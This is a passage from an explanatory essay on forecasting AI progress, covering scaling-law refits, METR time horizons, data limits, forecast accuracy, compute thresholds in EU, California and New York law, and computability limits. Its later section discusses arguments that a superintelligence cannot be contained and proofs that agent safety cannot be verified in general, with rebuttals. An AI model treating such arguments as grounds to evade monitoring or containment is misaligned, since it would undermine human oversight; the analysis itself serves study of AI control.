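Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their fit gave noticeably different constants:

| | Published in 2022 | Re-fit in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
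| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original team confirmed the main cause. Their software had averaged the errors over all the data points instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even worse. The early stop also produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check and got an interval more than forty times as wide, but still confirmed the main finding that model size and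 data should grow together.

The correction hardly matters at Chinchilla's own size, but it matters much more for forecasting how much compute a loss of 1.80 would take. With the original, unrounded constants, it would take about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, spent on a model of 365 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens. That is only twice the compute of the training run in the first section's example. With the re-fitted constants, no amount of compute is enough, because the loss can never fall below 1.82. But the re-fitted value of E has a standard error of 0.03, so it doesn't firmly rule out 1.80 either. The largest model in the data had about 16 billion parameters, which is too small to determine whether a loss of 1.80 is reachable.

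A better fitting program would not remove this ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for every curve that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Some of the spread came from imperfect fitting. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two curves whose errors were provably within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

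If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a factor of 14 to 146 is one to two years of progress. That is tolerable for a forecast but much too loose for a limit. The range also holds only if the formula has the right shape. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on larger runs than those used to fit it, and found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

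### From loss to abilities

Loss is a weaker guide to what a model can do, which is what most people care about. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, with no gradual improvement beforehand. For example, models in the GPT-3 family could hardly add three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then accuracy jumped.

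*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time scores 11%. At 90% per token it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%, so steady improvement per token can look like a sudden jump in the score. On one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of them all-or-nothing. When arithmetic answers received partial credit, the improvement was gradual.

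They were right about many of the examples, and a forecaster who measures partial credit can anticipate some abilities. But a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so for many purposes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) also reports tasks on which models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even under smooth scoring. A loss curve alone doesn't show where such a threshold lies.

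Scaling curves can also change slope. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but cite *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero and colleagues, 2023) for cases where simple ones fail. Caballero and colleagues smoothly joined several power laws, with a new exponent after each break, and the resulting curve fitted sudden improvements in arithmetic that a single power law could not. A break beyond the largest model yet trained may leave no sign in the data, so forecasters may not be able to predict it.

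A larger surprise came from computation that a model does while answering. The Chinchilla formula has no term for this, since N and D describe training. From 2024 developers trained models to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI announced one of these models, o3, in December 2024. It raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 55% to 72%. Some of this gain came from new training methods and some from the longer reasoning, but neither was visible in a curve of loss against model size and amount of training text.

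### Time horizons

Because loss is such an indirect measure, many forecasters prefer to extend a trend in abilities. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster.

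The time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and the growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart, and reports that a November 2026 update shows some capabilities still improving exponentially.

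The projected horizon depends heavily on the slope. Starting from GPT-5, a doubling time of 210 days gives a horizon of about 12 hours at the end of 2026, and one of 135 days gives about 31 hours. The forecast described in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* had a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Early in 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, which the slower trend would have reached only in December.

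As models became able to complete longer tasks, METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the task set had too few long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They acknowledge in the full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

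*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people took to complete the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same amount would not change the doubling time, but one that grew with task length would. Such an error could arise if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, for example, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for it.

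However, multiplying the horizon by the same factor can be much harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain some of the growth as models passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, but it can't explain the growth since GPT-5, which was already well beyond that range.

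METR's trend also covers only self-contained tasks whose answers a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on AI in their own research. Extending METR's trend with scores from other benchmarks gives a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, at 80% reliability. Naam's central estimate is about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes for Google's. When the same models are compared on both measures, the ratio falls to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

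Part of the gap may come from the conversion between benchmarks, or from internal tasks that nobody could have done. But a ratio of 33 is too large to ignore, and it agrees with METR's finding that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The exponential trend is good evidence about checkable tasks but much weaker evidence about research.

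The process behind the trend is changing too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the estimate is right, a trend line fitted to data from 2019 to 2025 leaves out a cause of progress that had little effect in those years.

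### Running out of text

Even if a scaling law holds, developers may run out of an input it requires. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022) predicted that AI developers would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Villalobos and colleagues revised this in 2024, after other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages work about as well for training as books and articles, and that models can learn from the same text several times. They now estimated a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three, which developers would fully use between 2026 and 2032.

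The re-fitted Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a rough idea of the timing. Under this rule, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model of 15 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so training this model would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The earlier example's run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 11 trillion tokens. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate developers would need about five more years to reach the limit.

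They may get there sooner. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the time falls from five years to three.

The first forecast has failed, because its deadline passed and AI progress sped up. The revised window has only just opened, so it is too early to judge that forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that all four main drivers of progress were still working in October. These are training on large bodies of text, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), more computation at run time, and software that lets models act as agents. The last three don't depend directly on new human writing. Genewein and colleagues think that data that models generate by acting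 in simulations and in the real world may get developers past the shortage fairly smoothly.

Running out of text might also matter less than it seems. With the re-fitted constants, the loss added by training on a finite amount of text falls from 0.075 for Chinchilla to 0.011 at 300 trillion tokens. Any amount of further text could lower the loss by only another 0.011. This estimate extends the formula far past the data it was fitted to, and nobody knows what abilities that last reduction might bring, so it is only a reason to doubt that running out of text would halt progress.

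### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters have now made enough predictions for specific dates to compare with results. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
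| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers and technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Many of the people who gave reasons for their revenue forecasts had assumed that revenue would keep growing two to three times a year. It grew about 4.8 times, so they would have guessed too low even if the survey had given them an up-to-date starting figure.

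Forecasts for 2026 were much less accurate. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel he belonged to. Models reached 40% within months and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models scored 53% a year early. His forecast for METR's 80% time horizon was better. He predicted 6 hours by the end of 2026, which looked about right in October, while most of the panel expected 3 hours, which models reached in April.

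Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also failed to see that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

A rough extrapolation shows how much this second point matters. It assumes that the odds of solving a problem (the share solved divided by the share unsolved) grow by the same factor each year. The FrontierMath score rose from 24% at the start of 2025 to 40.7% at the end, so the odds roughly doubled, and repeating that growth would give 60% at the end of 2026. Starting instead from the 2% scored just before o3, the odds grew 34-fold, and repeating that would give 96%. Both forecasts are much closer to the truth than 32%, though they use an end-of-year score that Todd did not have in August.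 But the two starting scores were only weeks apart, and the choice between them changes the forecast from 60% to 96%.

Expert judgment without a trend line did worse. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, a set of seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard exercises with known answers and making new discoveries. No benchmark measured that gap, so there was no trend to extend.

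Over the past 18 months, by Todd's count, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, has been among the most accurate, with events moving at 70 to 90% of the speed it described. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

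Trend extrapolation therefore has the better recent record, at least on benchmarks. It mostly underestimated progress because the trends got steeper, and the experts and the biological anchors forecast erred in the same direction. But 18 months of unusually fast progress are a poor test of forecasting methods, because the questions all depended on the same few AI companies and anyone who habitually guesses high would have scored well.

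The gap between human and AI forecasters is an example of a trend that reversed. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) recalls that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, which now looks about right. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. Yet the professionals' lead had grown from 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 to 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, before falling to 1.25 by spring 2026. Anyone who extended the trend in mid-2025 would have expected the human lead to keep growing.

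## Can training compute cap what a future model can do?

Forecasters use training compute to predict what AI will be able to do, and lawmakers use it to decide which models need oversight. Laws in Europe, California and New York place special duties on developers whose models took more than a fixed number of operations to train. These laws rely on a bounding argument that any model below the threshold, whatever its design, is unlikely to be dangerous enough to need those duties.

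Any limit that training compute places on what a model can do depends on how much ability developers can get from each operation, which increases every year, and not on a law of physics. Cotra estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below all of these legal thresholds, although a person starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

### The legal thresholds

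The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model can qualify by having "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has them if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold.

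California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. The law places its heaviest duties on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

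New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The version that legislators first passed in June 2025 also required a compute cost above $100 million, and it covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. Lawmakers have since brought the act closer to California's law.

### How algorithmic progress lowers the cap

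If developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability, a fixed line permits more ability each year. To measure how fast this happens, researchers need a scale that covers both old and new models, and most tests are too easy for one or too hard for the other. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using this formula:

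> score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and if α is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%. The formula assumes a single number can describe a model's capability. The researchers admit that this is not true, but the formula predicts most benchmark scores fairly well.

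On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which uses the same framework, describes how to use data on each model's training compute to estimate how much of such a trend came from more compute and how much from better software. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year, compared with threefold in the older estimate.

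If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and that requirement falls sixfold each year, it will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. With chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a 100-day training run would need about 29,000 chips today and 800 in two years.

Algorithmic progress may be faster for developers who are catching up with an ability that others already have. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a rate of about sixtyfold per year. A critic replied that this figure depends on models such as Grok 3 and Llama, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient algorithms with large amounts of compute. That is a good reason not to apply the figure to the leading companies. But a regulator who bases a compute threshold on an inefficient model will set it too high, and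 later developers will soon reach the same ability with less compute than the threshold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Algorithmic efficiency improves at different rates for models of different sizes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. They removed important improvements from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the remainder came from changes that help more at larger scale, above all the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of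 network, to transformers, which nearly all language models now use. With these changes included, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, but small models had improved far more slowly.

Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4 for a run of 10²¹ FLOP, and by another factor of 4 for every thousandfold increase in scale. The reduction is then a factor of 16 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 64 at 10²⁷. A rate measured on the largest models would therefore overstate how much a small developer gains. This makes the lowest figures in the table doubtful, since they apply the same rate down to 10²² FLOP.

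Some progress does not affect the cap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how hard engineers work to keep chips busy as data centres grow. This work lowers the cost of each operation but does not change the number of operations a model needs.

### Reasoning and distillation

The thresholds are based only on the computation used to train a model, not on the computation it does afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. A 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and a million tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10¹⁷. With the longer reasoning, the model can solve much harder problems without any increase in its training compute.

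Genewein and colleagues report research showing that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year from 2023, partly because of competition between providers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, but developers were also putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which training-compute thresholds do count.

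Distillation lets a small model learn from the outputs of a large one. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion parameters writes 2 trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a student with 20 billion parameters. Writing the text takes about 8 × 10²³ operations, and training the student takes about 2.4 × 10²³. The preamble of the EU's act lists generating synthetic data among the activities to count, but the total is about 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The student seldom matches its teacher at everything, but it benefits from the teacher's training, which may have taken a hundred times as much compute. New York's original clause on distillation addressed this problem directly. California's definition counts later changes to the same model but does not mention distillation.

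### Anthropic's disclosure

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study of scaling laws. He credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

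The disclosure was a surprise because Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as below 10²⁶ FLOP but expected future models to be much bigger (Willison, 2025). According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that the new figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company did not get below 10²⁶ FLOP by leaving part of the training out of the count.

Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, not all. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir_Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶, and guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶. Still, a Claude model below 10²⁶ is not a frontier model under California's definition, however capable it is. If Anthropic has trained even one model above that threshold, it remains a regulated developer, but it must publish transparency reports only for its frontier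 models.

The compute used to train a finished model is also a small part of what a developer uses. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations on the chips in the earlier example would cost about $140 million. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). The rest of such a bill pays for things like experiments and serving customers, which a threshold for individual models does not count.

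backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring compute. One proposal, called Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every data centre large enough to exploit them. If much smaller data centres are enough, a covert project becomes easier, and a pause could not safely last as long. Vladimir_Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, which nobody has established.

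### A cheap first filter

Compute thresholds are easier to defend if regulators use them only to choose which models to examine. A filter that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if it is easy to apply and somebody corrects its errors. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before they start it, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out what the California Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the law's definitions, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Kaplan's disclosure is evidence that outsiders cannot, since public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high.

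The department's first review is due by 1 January 2027, and it must repeat the review every year (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). But it can only make recommendations. An earlier draft let the state's Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation, but legislators removed this power (California Assembly, 2025). Each change to the threshold therefore needs a new law, and the compute needed for a given capability may fall sixfold in the meantime.

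It is not obvious whether lawmakers should raise or lower a compute threshold over time. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that lawmakers meant to focus on well-resourced companies at the frontier, and that more developers will cross a fixed threshold as compute grows. Lawmakers would have to raise the threshold about fourfold a year to keep covering only the largest training runs, which have grown at that rate, but lower it sixfold a year to keep covering a fixed level of danger. One threshold cannot do both for long, because the two required values would differ by a factor of 576 after two years.

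Lowering the line also brings in developers whose models are not dangerous. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed federal line of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller companies. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his claim that the line was about a hundredth of the compute of leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens this claim, since most of the year's Claude models were either below such a line or less than ten times above it. Sacks's concern about small companies may still be right, but a revenue test like California's could address much of it.

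### Alternatives to a compute line

Some proposals replace compute with another measure, such as spending. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Spending is easy to audit, but better algorithms reduce the spending needed to reach a given ability, just as they reduce the compute needed.

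*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting all the compute that a company uses to improve AI capabilities, not only the compute used to train released models. The limit would cover experiments to find better algorithms, which are one reason a cap on training compute alone may not limit what a future model can do. Companies would have an incentive to relabel their work as safety research or product development, so the proposal counts doubtful cases as capabilities work.

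OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, the model's prediction error before reinforcement learning. Loss already reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, so it tracks ability more closely than a count of operations does. But it doesn't measure what models learn afterwards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures published by Kaplan, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

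Kaplan would instead combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI contributes to developing its successors. Independent evaluators inside the companies would take part. A draft bill from Anthropic went further towards judging models by their effects. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

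These measures are closer to what regulators care about, but they are harder to apply. Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing one doesn't set an upper limit, because a better prompt or more reasoning might have succeeded. Someone also has to decide which models to test this thoroughly, and a compute threshold is one way to choose. California may not use compute alone to make that choice. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

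## What can no program do, however clever?

Better algorithms get more ability from each operation, so they loosen any limit based on training compute. But other limits apply to every algorithm, including those nobody has written yet. In the 1930s logicians proved that no program can solve certain problems, however fast the computer or long the run. An AI system that runs on a digital computer is a program, so these theorems apply to it whatever its design. The theorems still stand, but many of the conclusions people drew from them about AI were wrong.

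### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. For example, a program could test even numbers one by one and stop when it finds one above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false. A program that could always tell whether other programs halt would settle many such conjectures automatically. Alan Turing's work of 1936 shows that no such program can exist:

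1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the code of any program, together with an input, and always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Write a new program, G, that takes the code of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own code. If H outputs "halts", G enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", G stops.
3. Now give G its own code. If H outputs "halts", G loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", G stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

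The proof uses no fact about H except its output, so it applies even if H is a superintelligent AI. But each candidate for H fails on a G built specifically for it, and there is no single program that every checker gets wrong. For example, a checker that always outputs "halts" is right about any program that halts. Forecasts about AI usually need the stronger claim that there is a particular task no machine can do.

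### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. A property of behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for all programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a simple example: no program can always tell whether another program adds 1 to a number.

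*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general form of the proof, which turns any such recogniser into a solution of the halting problem. For any program P, we can write a second program that first runs P and then adds 1 to whatever number it receives. The second program adds 1 if P halts and never outputs anything if P runs forever. A recogniser for programs that add 1 could therefore be used to determine whether any program P halts, which is impossible.

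In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues replaced "adds 1" with "harms humans". They concluded that nobody could contain a superintelligence, even in principle, because it could run any program on any input.

This goes well beyond what they proved. They define containment as stopping the AI whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. A more cautious controller could block every action that it cannot show to be safe. It would also block many harmless actions, but it would not have to solve the halting problem. The argument would also imply that people cannot contain an ordinary laptop, since a laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, yet people do this without difficulty.

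### Proving things about one program

Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program behaves well. Suppose a loop starts with a positive whole number, subtracts 1 on each pass and stops at zero. It must halt, because a whole number cannot keep falling forever without reaching zero. Turing proposed this method of proof in 1949, and modern tools search automatically for a quantity that always falls. These tools can output "unknown", so they avoid the halting problem, which some programmers had wrongly thought made them hopeless. In *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko describe a tool that can analyse more than 20,000 lines of code at a time, which they tested on device drivers.

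*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to AI. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always satisfies a given rule, but developers can build a model that provably does. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. A developer can add a filter that checks each output against the rule and replaces any forbidden output with an acceptable one. The combined system obeys the rule whatever the network does, though it is hard to write a rule that captures what people want.

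The guarantee can also fail if the developer runs the network in a loop, as AI agents do, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents in which a language model writes programs and runs them on a computer. They prove that no algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. They also show that checking each agent separately is not enough, because agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together.

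Real computers have finite memory, which makes the halting problem solvable in principle. A program with a fixed amount of memory must either halt or return to an earlier state and then repeat forever. But even 400 bits of memory have more possible states than the universe can have performed operations. Franco and Gershenson find that their safety problem becomes decidable under such limits but remains intractable. Restricting the program's design therefore helps far more than pointing out that its memory is finite.

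Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted designs and rejected them. They argued that a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input, and that formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs and inputs. They may be right that verifying such a system is too difficult, but that is an engineering judgement, and Rice's theorem does not support it.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

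A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. By the second theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* puts it, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that no machine can do everything a human mind can:

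1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows definite rules, so its possible outputs are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, Gödel's method yields a sentence that means "this sentence is unprovable in S". The machine cannot produce it, and the sentence is therefore true.
3. A person can follow this reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can do something that the machine cannot. The same argument works against any other machine, so the mind is not a machine.

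Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms does not help, because the improved machine has a new Gödel sentence. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other way, and called the question they cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial".

The standard reply is that step 3 assumes too much. Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true if S is consistent, and S can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person must know that S is consistent. If S describes the person's own reasoning, that means knowing that human reasoning is consistent, which nobody has shown. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* reports two answers from Lucas, that people's contradictions are mistakes which they correct when they notice them, and that we may have to assume our own consistency in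 order to think at all. But even a necessary assumption could be false. Many competent mathematicians accepted a faulty proof of the four-colour theorem from 1879 until 1890.

The physicist Roger Penrose offered a new version in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a falsehood, so F must be sound. F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F, must also be sound. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ also describes my reasoning, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded from this contradiction that no formal system captures human reasoning.

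The contradiction shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the assumption that I know my reasoning is sound, because he argues that it leads to a contradiction by itself. Paul Benacerraf raised a separate difficulty in 1967, which is that the system that describes a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could work out its Gödel sentence. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that it can never solve.

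### No free lunch

In the 1990s, the physicist David Wolpert and colleagues proved the no-free-lunch theorems for learning and search. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning algorithm does equally well on cases it has not seen.

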